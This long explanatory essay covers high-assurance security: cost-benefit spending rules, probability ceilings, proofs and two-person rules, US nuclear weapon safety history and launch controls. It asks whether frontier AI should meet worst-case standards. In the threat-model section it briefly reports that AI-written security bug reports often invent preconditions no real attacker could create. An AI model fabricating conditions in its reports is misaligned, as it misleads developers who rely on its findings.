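# Near-worst-case guarantees in high-assurance security, and whether frontier AI calls for them

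## What ordinary security tolerates and what a near-worst-case standard asks

In security engineering, a near-worst-case guarantee is a supported claim that a named failure will not happen, or will stay below a very small probability, under every condition within stated assumptions. Most systems have no such guarantee. A bank or a software company expects some break-ins, spends money to make them rarer and less costly, and accepts the rest. A few groups, mostly in or near the military, have asked for much more: the designers of nuclear warheads, the commands that can launch them, the custodians of classified cryptographic keys, the makers of cross-domain guards (devices that inspect and limit what passes between networks of different classification), and researchers who prove mathematically that the core of an operating system does what it should. Writers on AI safety now disagree about whether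 frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should meet the same standard.

### How ordinary security decides

Ordinary security practice begins with a threat model, a statement of which attackers and accidents a defence must withstand and which it may ignore. An online clothes shop plans for thieves who try stolen passwords in bulk, but not for a foreign intelligence service that bribes the shop's staff. *Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015) relays a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that reduces threat modelling to whether or not the adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In the joke, a good password will probably be enough against anyone except Mossad, which no defence can stop.

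A threat model helps show which flaws are urgent. Researchers have broken into nearly every electronic system in modern cars. Zanero (2023), in *Security Coming of Age*, considers what an attacker might want: to interfere with the driving, extract personal data, or steal the car. Only thieves are common, so flaws that don't help thieves should be fixed in the long run but are no reason to panic today. A threat model also determines what counts as a flaw. AI-written bug reports often invent preconditions that no real attacker could bring about, so defnull, in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, advises developers to ask for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic circumstances.

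Once the attackers are identified, the defender estimates the losses they could cause and buys protection only while it costs less than the losses it prevents. Lampson (2000) explains this reasoning in *Computer Security in the Real World*. Good defences against determined attackers exist, but they are expensive. Banks have spent a century learning to protect safe deposit boxes with steel, concrete, time locks, alarms and multiple keys, and customers use the boxes only for things that they seldom need and could hardly replace. They keep everything else at home behind an ordinary lock, which is adequate because the police catch enough burglars that burglary doesn't pay well.

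As a formula, the rule is to buy a defence when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the yearly probability of the loss without the defence, p₁ the probability with it, L the size of the loss and C the yearly cost of the defence. Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance each year of a data breach that would cost it $2 million. A monitoring service at $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 4%. That fall is worth 0.06 × $2,000,000 = $120,000, so the firm buys. A further upgrade, at $80,000 a year, would bring the chance from 4% to 3%. It is worth only $20,000, and the firm declines. The remaining 4% chance of losing $2 million is the firm's residual risk: the risk that remains, and that the firm knowingly accepts, after its defences are in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves out the acceptance in its glossary entry *residual risk*, and counts whatever risk is left.

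Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb turned this yes-or-no rule into a theory of how much to spend. In their 2002 model, v is the probability of a breach with no new spending, S(z) is the probability after the firm spends z, and L is the loss from a breach. The firm picks the z that maximizes (v − S(z)) × L − z, which happens where one more dollar of spending removes one dollar of expected loss. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) recount in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that for two broad families of S, the best z never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. In the example above, the expected loss is $200,000 and the ceiling is about $74,000, so the $50,000 service is below it. Other shapes of S can make the best z higher, but never higher than the expected loss, because spending can't save more than that.

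The 37% benchmark's weak point is its inputs. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) repeats the benchmark for an era of AI-driven attacks, but lists several reasons it is hard to apply: nobody can observe the savings from an attack that never happened, breach probabilities are extremely uncertain, catastrophic losses are hard to price, and part of the damage falls on customers and suppliers whose losses the firm has no reason to count. Lampson (2009) observed that organisations swing between too much security and too little because they don't know these numbers. The numbers also go out of date. *The day after the zero-days* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, argues that the usual practice of patching flaws as they come to light stops working once people can discover flaws much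 faster. Its author reports that most security chiefs already know this but lack the budget, executive backing and engineers to do anything else.

Official guidance in the United States is similar. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) calls a system adequately secure when it meets a minimum tolerable level and is also "as secure as reasonably practicable", which means that any further gain in security would do disproportionate harm to cost, schedule or performance. NIST wrote this for federal systems other than national security systems, though officials may apply it to those too. Lampson also treats national security as a different case, because the stakes are much higher and there are no police or courts to punish the attacker, so preventing mistakes matters more.

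### Three forms of guarantee

In theory, the cost-benefit rule can require very strict security. If the loss is a trillion dollars, cutting its probability by one in a million is worth a million dollars. But to apply the rule, someone must know a probability to six decimal places, often for an event that has never happened.

A near-worst-case guarantee avoids part of this difficulty. The cost-benefit rule works with an average, in which each condition that the system might meet counts in proportion to its likelihood. The guarantee drops those weights. Let A be the set of conditions that the stated assumptions allow, F the named failure, and ε a very small number or zero. The claim is then

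P(F | c) ≤ ε for every condition c in A

so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. Take a lock that one wrong key in 10,000 will open. A stranger with a random key gets in 0.01% of the time, and most owners would be content with that. A burglar who knows which key works gets in every time, and a guarantee has to cover that burglar unless the assumptions openly leave him out.

Security designers can assume the worst case without expecting it to happen. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) gives the example of the cryptographers who invented public-key encryption. They knew that most messages have no eavesdropper, but they assumed that every message had one because a method that works under that assumption also works in every milder case.

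Engineers have given such guarantees in three forms. In one, they set a ceiling on the probability of failure, ε, at a small positive number and argue that no condition on their list raises the probability above it. The American criterion of one in a million for accidental nuclear detonation is an example. Testing alone can seldom establish a probability that low. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Engineers therefore add physical reasoning about how each part behaves and an argument about how the parts' failure rates combine.

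Another form is a proof under listed assumptions, which sets ε at zero. In this method, called formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what the system must and must not do, then construct a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets it on every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, on which the rest depends). NIST associates formally specified and verified security policies with the highest level of assurance.

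The remaining form is a structural rule, under which no single person or part can cause the failure. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, or two custodians must both be present whenever anyone handles a secret key. Nobody has to estimate how likely an officer is to go mad or sell secrets, because the claim is only that one such officer is not enough. Computer scientists call this separation of privilege. The field also has room for the view that security is economics and that a defender need only make a break-in expensive. *Protection of Information*, a set of study notes on a classic paper about protecting computer systems, lists that view, called "work factor", among the same design principles as separation of privilege.

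The standard is called "near" worst-case because A never contains everything. A probability ceiling can be wrong because of an accident that nobody listed, or because engineers wrongly assumed that safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 trials. If they are independent, both fail once in 10,000 trials. But if an event such as a fire disables both once in every 1,000 trials, the true rate is a little worse than one in 1,000, and the engineers' estimate is off by a factor of more than ten.

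*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, contains an example of this mistake. A programmer encrypts a password file, hides the key elsewhere on the disk, encrypts that key too, and continues until there are seven keys in seven hiding places. An attacker who has reached the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which also exposes the other five. Yudkowsky prefers to store passwords only in a scrambled form that cannot practically be reversed, so the defence doesn't depend on the file staying hidden.

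Proofs and structural rules rest on their own assumptions, which can fail. A proof about a program does not cover faults in the chip that runs it, and a program can meet its specification while doing harm that the specification's writers forgot to forbid. A rule that requires two people fails if they conspire, or if one does not understand what the other is doing. Assumptions can also stop being true, and NIST warns that moving a system to a new environment may invalidate the ones that made it trustworthy. NIST also holds that nobody can know every form of adversity in advance or guarantee that no loss of any kind will occur. None of the institutions described here has a true worst-case guarantee, which would depend on no assumptions.

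### Accidents and opponents

Safety, in the narrow sense, is protection against accidents, while security is protection against an intelligent opponent. The two overlap, and a warhead, for example, needs protection from both lightning and theft. NIST deliberately words its definition of security to match a common definition of safety, partly because a networked machine cannot be safe if strangers can take control of it. But evidence that is enough to show a system is protected against accidents can be useless for showing that it is protected against an opponent.

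Lampson notes that software with many happy users often contains thousands of bugs, because ordinary use reaches only a tiny fraction of the software's possible states. An attacker steers it towards the rest. MIRI's dialogue gives the example of a program that takes in one kilobyte of data, and so can receive roughly 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of those inputs make it misbehave, they are only one in 10^2300 of the total, and random data arriving a billion times a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may be able to go straight to one. Yudkowsky adds that any process that searches for the bad inputs, malicious or not, makes the record of ordinary use a poor guide.

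A ceiling on probability works best for accidents, such as a fire involving a warhead, because accidents do not adapt to the defences and engineers can test components in fires. A spy studies the defences and changes plans when they change, so the estimated chance of a successful theft depends as much on the spy's skill and patience as on the vault. Proofs and structural rules are more reliable against spies because they do not depend on frequencies. If a program is proven to meet its specification for every input, no attacker can find an input that makes it violate the specification, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

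### The property and the evidence for it

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system has a claimed property, as distinct from the property itself. A program might, by luck, contain no exploitable bug without anyone being in a position to know it. NIST similarly distinguishes trust, a belief that may be unfounded, from trustworthiness, which has been demonstrated. One successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, so a long clean record is weak assurance for a near-worst-case claim.

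Assurance is feasible only because not every part of a system needs it. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and its size depends on the security policy the owner wants. Lampson gives two examples. If an office network's only policy is that its machines may use the internet solely to browse the web, the trusted computing base is the firewall, including its settings. If the policy is that each user of a shared Unix computer may read system files but otherwise read and write only their own, the trusted computing base includes the hardware, the kernel and every program that can alter system files. Because that is a lot of software to be sure about, designers who want strong assurance put the security decision in one small, separate component and keep it simple enough for people to check.

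In Lampson's account, perfect security would require specifications for these parts that are strong enough to enforce the policy, and each part would have to meet its specification. He wrote in 2000 that people had seldom attempted this level of assurance and that nearly everyone settles for something much weaker. The usual substitute is defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection in the hope that no attacker gets through all of them at once. Lampson thinks this helps in practice but is clear that it guarantees nothing.

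### Why the question comes up for AI

Yudkowsky and some other writers hold that advanced AI must meet a worst-case standard like the one that security demands. A commenter on the forum post *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* objects that the "security mindset" urged on AI developers is non-standard, and that security professionals give little credit for pointing out a failure that is merely possible. This is a fair description of most of the industry. The clothes shop and the car maker do not plan for every conceivable attack, and defnull wants to see the attack work. But the security and safety engineers responsible for warheads, launch systems, classified keys, cross-domain guards and verified kernels have demanded something close to a worst-case guarantee.

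## Nuclear warheads: keeping accidental detonation below one in a million

The United States limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million for each warhead in each accident, such as a plane crash or a fire. The Pentagon adopted that limit in 1968, after several American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed.

### Sealed pits and the Goldsboro accident

Early nuclear weapons were hard to set off by accident because their core, or pit, of plutonium or uranium travelled separately from the ordinary high explosive that would squeeze it. Crews inserted the core only shortly before use, sometimes in flight. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, counts five accidents in 1950, none of which carried a risk of nuclear explosion.

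In the late 1950s designers began to seal the core into the weapon at the factory. They did so because nobody can realistically insert a core into a missile's warhead during flight, and because sealed weapons are easier to maintain and expose workers to less radiation (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). But from then on, only switches and similar devices kept stray electricity away from the detonators of a complete bomb. In 1958 a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero". But a 1959 study by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for making a weapon's parts work together safely, concluded that safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons that were ready to fire. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces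 both documents.

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Sandia's reports on the accident, which the National Security Archive (2022) has published in fuller form, describe what happened inside them. The breakup pulled the safing pins out of the first bomb. Its parachute opened, its battery started, and it went through the normal arming sequence on the way down. A single switch, the arm/safe switch, was still at "safe" and kept the bomb from exploding. The second bomb's parachute stayed closed, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact with the ground turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also happened to break the switch's contacts.

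Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. He found that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms, which left a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe. Jones also knew of flights on which a short circuit or a crew member's mistake had already moved that switch out of its safe position. The three other mechanisms failed together because an accident can mimic the conditions of a real attack, as Donnell (2011) states in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*. A bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose.

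In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five nuclear weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat. Wolfgang thinks the designers had not anticipated that combination. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The next day, the Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert.

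### The Walske criteria

The military had tried before to decide how much risk it could tolerate. Weaver describes an early Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes and similar disasters. The study recommended a ceiling of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. At one in 125 per year, the chance of at least one explosion in 50 years is about a third. A second study gave a figure of one in 10 million for a weapon kept in storage for its whole life. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, its figures for a detonation in any decade were one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb.

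By the 1960s, the usual requirement was that the chance of accidental detonation be below one in a million, but nobody had settled what that figure applied to. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by the engineer who ran Sandia's first nuclear safety department, reproduces a typical requirement that gave no unit, so the figure could apply to one weapon or the whole stockpile, and to a year or a lifetime. This worried Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of building the weapons. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the national risk was 10,000 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 100, which no official could defend.

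It was also unclear whether the probability should assume that an accident had happened. Some agencies calculated the chance of an explosion given an accident, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident. Suppose a weapon is in a crash once every 1,000 years on average, and one crash in 1,000 sets it off. The first method gives a one-in-1,000 chance of an explosion per crash, while the second gives a more reassuring one in a million per year.

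Sandia's designers told Walske that they had meant one in a million per accident, for each weapon involved. He kept that figure for accidents and set a much lower one for everyday conditions. His letter of March 14, 1968 limits the probability that malfunctions of a weapon's own components cause a premature nuclear detonation when the weapon has received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. A memo the following month added a rule on "one-point safety", for when a bullet or a crash sets off the high explosive at a single point.

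| Condition | Probability must not exceed | Counted per |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal storage and operation, before the prearm signal or launch | 1 in 10⁹ | weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before the prearm signal or launch | 1 in 10⁶ | exposure or accident |
| High explosive detonates from any one point | 1 in 10⁶, for a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | such detonation |

Normal environments are those the weapon must survive in full working order. Abnormal ones, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a fire on a ship, may ruin the weapon but must not make it explode. The one-point rule also required the safety to come from the nuclear design itself, without any added safing device. Warheads had a looser limit of one in 10,000 between launch and the final arming signal. For 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal environments of 10⁻⁹ per weapon gives a national risk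 of one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetimes, which Stevens calls probably acceptable.

The limit for accidents has the form of a near-worst-case guarantee because it applies to a weapon that is already in a fire, however rare such fires are. Its scope is narrow. It doesn't cover someone deliberately sending the weapon the right signals, a danger the military handles with guards, coded locks, and rules about who may be alone with a weapon. It also counts only a nuclear explosion as a failure, so the accidents at Palomares and Thule, which helped bring about the rule, would not count as failures under it.

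### Why tests could not supply the numbers

Walske's letter set the ceilings but gave no method for showing that a weapon met them. The obvious one is to put weapons through accidents and count explosions. Let p be the true probability that a weapon explodes in an accident, and suppose that engineers run n independent trials and see no explosion. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

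e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Engineers need about three million trials without a failure to support a probability of one in a million, and three billion to support one in a billion. Wolfgang gives a lower figure for a single one-in-a-million safety component, tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, but points out that the factories would never make that many for the weapons themselves.

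The accident record is only weak evidence of safety. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. With n = 32, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 9%, so the record is compatible with one accident in eleven ending in a nuclear explosion. This figure is rough because some accidents involved several bombs, and in others the core was not inside the bomb.

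More tests would not have solved the problem either, because the bound holds only if the trials resemble future accidents. Donnell writes that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. Destructive tests are extremely expensive, some of the necessary facilities don't exist, and no number of tests would cover every way that fire, crushing, shock and stray current might combine.

Another approach was to calculate the probability. Defense Department contractors drew fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to disaster, and estimated probabilities from them. Sandia's staff had to review this work as technical advisers. Stevens distrusted the results, which were usually 10⁻¹⁰ or less even though nobody had the failure data to justify them. He and a colleague agreed to put no probabilities in nuclear safety analyses. A project called HOTPOINT convinced him that the method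 was hopeless for existing designs. To avoid secrecy rules, his staff took the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches roughly like those of an early weapon, and ran it through a program that searched for ways it could fail. Even this circuit had far too many potential failure paths for anyone to examine.

### The burned circuit boards

When Stevens set up his department in 1968 and 1969, he told his staff that their new approach must not depend on probabilistic arguments. He wanted to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. That required knowing what accidents do to electrical parts, but Sandia's engineers had been guessing. They had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud.

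Experiments showed that these guesses were wrong. Plastic that insulates circuits at ordinary temperatures can conduct electricity once it chars. Every plastic that Sandia tested for encasing circuit boards did this within some range of temperature and time, so engineers had to expect short circuits between parts that were meant to be isolated from each other. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and a blow or a stray signal could close a switch. Sandia collected the wreckage in a "burned board room" to show its managers and visiting Pentagon officials.

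One result affected the W72, a weapon that had only just entered production. A heavy current in its ground circuit could char a board and spatter metal across it. Sandia asked for production to stop and for the few finished units to be returned, and then added fuses.

After these findings, the engineers could not predict how an ordinary circuit would behave in a fire, so they looked for a design whose behaviour they could predict from a few well-understood physical properties. Stevens dates the basic idea to mid-1969, while the materials tests were still going on.

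### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The arrangement is called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear weapons, describes it in general terms. (Surety is the US nuclear establishment's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together.)

Designers first isolate the parts essential for detonation by enclosing them in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. The space inside is called the exclusion region. If the barrier holds, the condition of the wiring outside hardly matters, so engineers don't need to trace every path a short circuit might take through that wiring.

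The barrier needs a gateway for genuine arming signals, because a weapon that no signal could reach would be useless. The gateway is a strong link, a switch built to stay locked through severe shock, heat and voltage. The second principle, incompatibility, requires the signal that opens a strong link to be unlike anything an accident could produce. Many older switches failed this test because they moved when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, which a loose wire could easily supply. A strong link opens only for its "unique signal", a particular pattern of long and short pulses, and locks up if it receives a wrong pattern. Engineers compare the patterns with natural signals to make sure that lightning or static could not produce them.

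Each firing set has two strong links. One responds to a pattern that represents human intent, which the weapon does not store and a person has to enter. The other responds to a pattern generated when sensors detect the expected flight path. The Goldsboro accident shows why the second link is not enough by itself. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating plane can go through something like its normal flight, but it would not receive the intent signal.

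No barrier survives every fire, and a hot enough fire will eventually soften both strong links. The third principle, inoperability, addresses this. Designers choose a component the weapon needs in order to fire, such as a capacitor, and make it fail permanently at a much lower temperature than the strong links or the barrier. This component is called the weak link, and ideally it sits next to the strong link so that both are exposed to the same heat. Wolfgang calls the result a "thermal race" and compares it to a fire that reaches an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock. The ice cream, like the weak link, melts long before the lock gives way.

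A weapon built this way is safe in a fire if the weak link fails before the strong links and the barrier do. Engineers can check this order of failure from melting points and laboratory tests, without knowing which plane will crash or how. This is a large improvement over the older approach, which worked only for accidents that somebody had thought of. The design still relies on assumptions, because the weak link must also fail first under crushing and other kinds of damage.

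### What independence is worth

The fourth principle, independence, supplies the number. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reported that analysis and tests gave confidence in a single strong link to better than one part in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, that is the level that about 3,000 clean trials could support. If the two strong links fail independently, the probability that both fail is

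10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

which is Walske's limit for accidents. For normal conditions the designers count a third safeguard, an ordinary safety switch that they assume an accident would destroy, and three factors of one in 1,000 give one in a billion. Engineers who could never demonstrate a one-in-a-million part can therefore claim a one-in-a-million system.

Now suppose that 10% of each strong link's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared manufacturing fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability of losing both is then the shared part plus the chance that two separate failures coincide:

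0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0000008 ≈ 1 in 10,000

That is a hundred times the allowed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third strong link with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. Even if only one failure in 1,000 is shared, the total risk is double what the simple multiplication gives.

The 10% is an illustration. The true share for American weapons is not public and may not be known. Tests can't easily reveal it, because each strong link could pass its own 3,000 trials while the shared fault remained hidden. To rule the fault out by experiment, engineers would again need millions of trials, this time of the pair together. So the case for independence rests mostly on design. The two strong links use different patterns, and the weak link guards against a fierce fire, a common cause that would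 otherwise defeat both. Weaver warns that true independence gets harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

The Drell panel saw nothing special about the figure of one in a million and judged it "physically impossible" to confirm such figures quantitatively for all contingencies. It wanted permanent "red teams" to look for dangers the designers had missed, and it wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who claimed a weapon was safe. In the three years before the panel's report, faster computers had allowed three-dimensional simulations of accidental detonations for the first time. For some warheads already in the stockpile, the risk turned out to be greater than the older two-dimensional models had suggested.

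### Always and never

The military wants a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never explodes otherwise. These aims conflict, because every added safety device is one more part that can fail in war. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers proposed sensors that would keep a missile warhead's circuits open until launch. The Army objected that another switch would make the warhead less reliable. Sandia's name for the sensors, "goofproofers", also met resistance from Air Force officers, who replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive.

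In 1968 Walske wrote that he expected his criteria to add nothing to development times or costs. He may have been nearly right about new electrical systems, since the Drell panel called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive. But both the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to refit thousands of existing weapons. In 1974 the Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon should be retired or refitted. Stevens described the response as "mostly delaying actions", and some defence officials who attended a briefing on the burned boards were furious.

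A formal review in the mid-1970s found that analysts could not calculate how unsafe the existing weapons were in some abnormal environments. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The 3/n bound shows that the lack of past accidents was weak evidence for that conclusion.

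The first weapon with ENDS entered the stockpile in 1977. At the start of 1990, 22 years after Walske's letter, 52% of the stockpile had it. The panel said the remaining weapons did not meet the criteria. They included the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert beside runways, where an engine fire or another plane's crash could reach it. Engineers had raised concerns about the weapon since 1974, but the Air Force did not take it off the alert bombers until 1990, after the problem had become public.

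Some safety features would have reduced military performance as well as costing money. According to figures the House Armed Services Committee published, it took an impact at 1,200 to 1,300 miles per hour to detonate insensitive high explosive, compared with about 100 for conventional explosive. The main benefit is a lower risk of scattering plutonium, which a detonation of one warhead's explosive could spread over roughly 100 square kilometres. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. By 1990 a quarter of the stockpile had it. Nuclear artillery shells had little room for it, and in 1983 officials decided against it for the W88, the warhead of the Navy's new Trident II missile. Using it would have meant somewhat smaller explosions, perhaps 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The officials considered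 the safety benefit minor because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places.

The panel was less sure, because the W88 warheads sit in a ring around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate. If it detonated while a crew was loading the missile, fragments might strike the explosive in a warhead at several points at once, which could cause a nuclear yield. The one-point criterion does not cover this case. In 2011 Donnell wrote that designers had to evaluate the danger of detonation from several points in an accident, but that nobody had yet developed a design requirement for it.

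The Department of Defense now says that every American warhead meets the criteria, although not every type has every safety feature. Some critics think the effort went too far. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, puts the risk of death from a nuclear weapons accident at very roughly a millionth of the risk from other accidents, and argues that the pursuit of maximum safety mainly protected jobs and funding at the weapons laboratories. The accident record suggests that the danger to the public has been small so far. But any estimate of the total risk must include the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, which nobody has been able to measure.

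## Nuclear launch: the two-person rule and coded locks

The one-in-a-million limit covers only accidents. To prevent deliberate misuse of its warheads, the US military relies mainly on two measures: a rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and locks that open only with a code from higher command. Both restrain everyone below the president, who alone may order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody else's agreement.

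### The four surety standards

The policy behind these measures is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), or DoD Instruction 3150.02. It contains four standards, which require the military to prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon that has been in an accident, or that a crew has jettisoned
2. deliberate arming, launching or release of a weapon, except under a war order or at the direction of competent authority
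3. inadvertent arming, launching or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones
4. unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or its unauthorized arming or launch.

The first three are the same as in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which sets out how the armed services should apply the policy. The fourth is new; the old version asked only for "adequate security". Deborah Rosenblum, a department official, said in the press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the existing standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department wanted to account for digital threats because it is replacing Cold War equipment with systems that depend much more on software. Its glossary still defines access to a weapon as close physical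 proximity, so remote tampering with a weapon's software would presumably fall under "unauthorized actions" instead.

The new wording was probably not yet in force in mid-2026. The instruction delays any change to the standards until the department publishes new implementing rules and the services revise theirs. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a public list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), has entries up to July 10, 2026, but shows no change to the 2014 manual since May 2021 or to the manual on personnel reliability since May 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), which updated the service's policy in January, cites the new instruction alongside the old manual. The Energy Department, which is responsible for designing and building the warheads, has its own rules. Its *DOE O 452.4E* (2026), dated August 5, directs staff and contractors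 to set up programmes for "digital assurance" as needed.

All four standards use the word "prevent", which the department defines as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, adding that it "does not imply absolute assurance". For accidental detonation, the 2014 manual includes the numerical limits that Carl Walske set in 1968. Deliberate misuse is harder to quantify, and the main safeguard against it is the two-person rule.

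### The two-person rule in practice

Under the manual, at least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. They must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task.

The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave the rule in more detail. Each member of a team had to be certified as reliable, trained in nuclear surety, assigned to the task, familiar with its surety requirements, and able to spot a wrong act promptly. The last requirement excludes many people whom a commander would otherwise trust. For example, a guard who can't tell a test connection from an arming connection wouldn't notice a technician making the wrong one.

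Commanders marked out "no-lone zones", where at least two qualified people had to be present during any task. It was a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if the person never touched it. The guard who controlled the entrance could not count as the second person for someone inside. Two people with only interim certificates could not form a team, and an unqualified visitor needed an escort of two.

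The Air Force also allowed practical exceptions to the two-person rule. Someone could use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved if the lavatory gave no access to the weapon, and a team member could go briefly out of sight when constant observation was unsafe or physically impossible. The Air Force allowed other exceptions in emergencies. The instruction barred pilots with interim certificates from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot could fly one alone.

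Seals protected equipment when nobody was watching. Teams ran wire through switches, covers and handles and closed it with a marked or numbered seal, so that moving any of these parts would break the wire. Only a two-person team could install and check a seal, and the people who stored the seals could not install them. A broken seal led to an investigation, and the unit had to keep control of the system until it had resolved the matter.

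The military also screens everyone who handles nuclear weapons or controls access to them, under its personnel reliability programme. Commanders and medical staff look for signs of unreliability, such as drug abuse or emotional instability, for as long as the person does the job. Another rule applies to people with access to Sigma 14, an Energy Department category of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections and detonate it. They may not serve on a two-person team that could give access to a weapon.

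How much the rule guarantees depends on the task. During maintenance, the second person must notice a wrong act and then stop it. Let d be the probability that the second person notices, and s the probability that, having noticed, the person manages to stop the act. Given that someone attempts sabotage, the chance that it succeeds is

1 − d × s

If d and s are both 99%, about one attempt in 50 succeeds. These figures are invented, but they show how far the rule is from Walske's limit for accidents. For fewer than one in a million sabotage attempts to succeed, d and s would both have to be almost exactly 1, and no training programme could demonstrate that. The overall risk is low only if attempts are rare, and the screening is meant to keep them rare.

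A missile launch is better protected because the second person can stop a rogue officer by doing nothing. The two officers in a Minuteman launch capsule must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. For an immediate launch, the crew of a second capsule must also send the command.

### Permissive action links

The two-person rule does not stop two people who act together. Permissive action links, which are coded locks on a weapon's arming circuits, stop them if the locks work, because the crew doesn't have the code. The manual describes similar systems for bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers, and for intercontinental missiles, which need a code before launch.

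President Kennedy ordered the first large installation of coded locks in June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The order covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them, but not the whole American arsenal.

Wiesner's memo includes a short threat model. He listed four dangers that a lock might address, in order of technical difficulty:

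- a single psychotic individual
- a failure to meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- unauthorized use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat
- seizure of a weapon by an organized group or a foreign power.

Existing measures dealt with the first danger at least partly. Wiesner thought the available locks would give "further and probably decisive protection" against it, and would deter troops who held the weapons from using them without orders. He did not think the locks could fully deal with the fourth danger. A group that had captured a weapon would have time to work around the lock, so engineers would need to develop a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if anyone tried.

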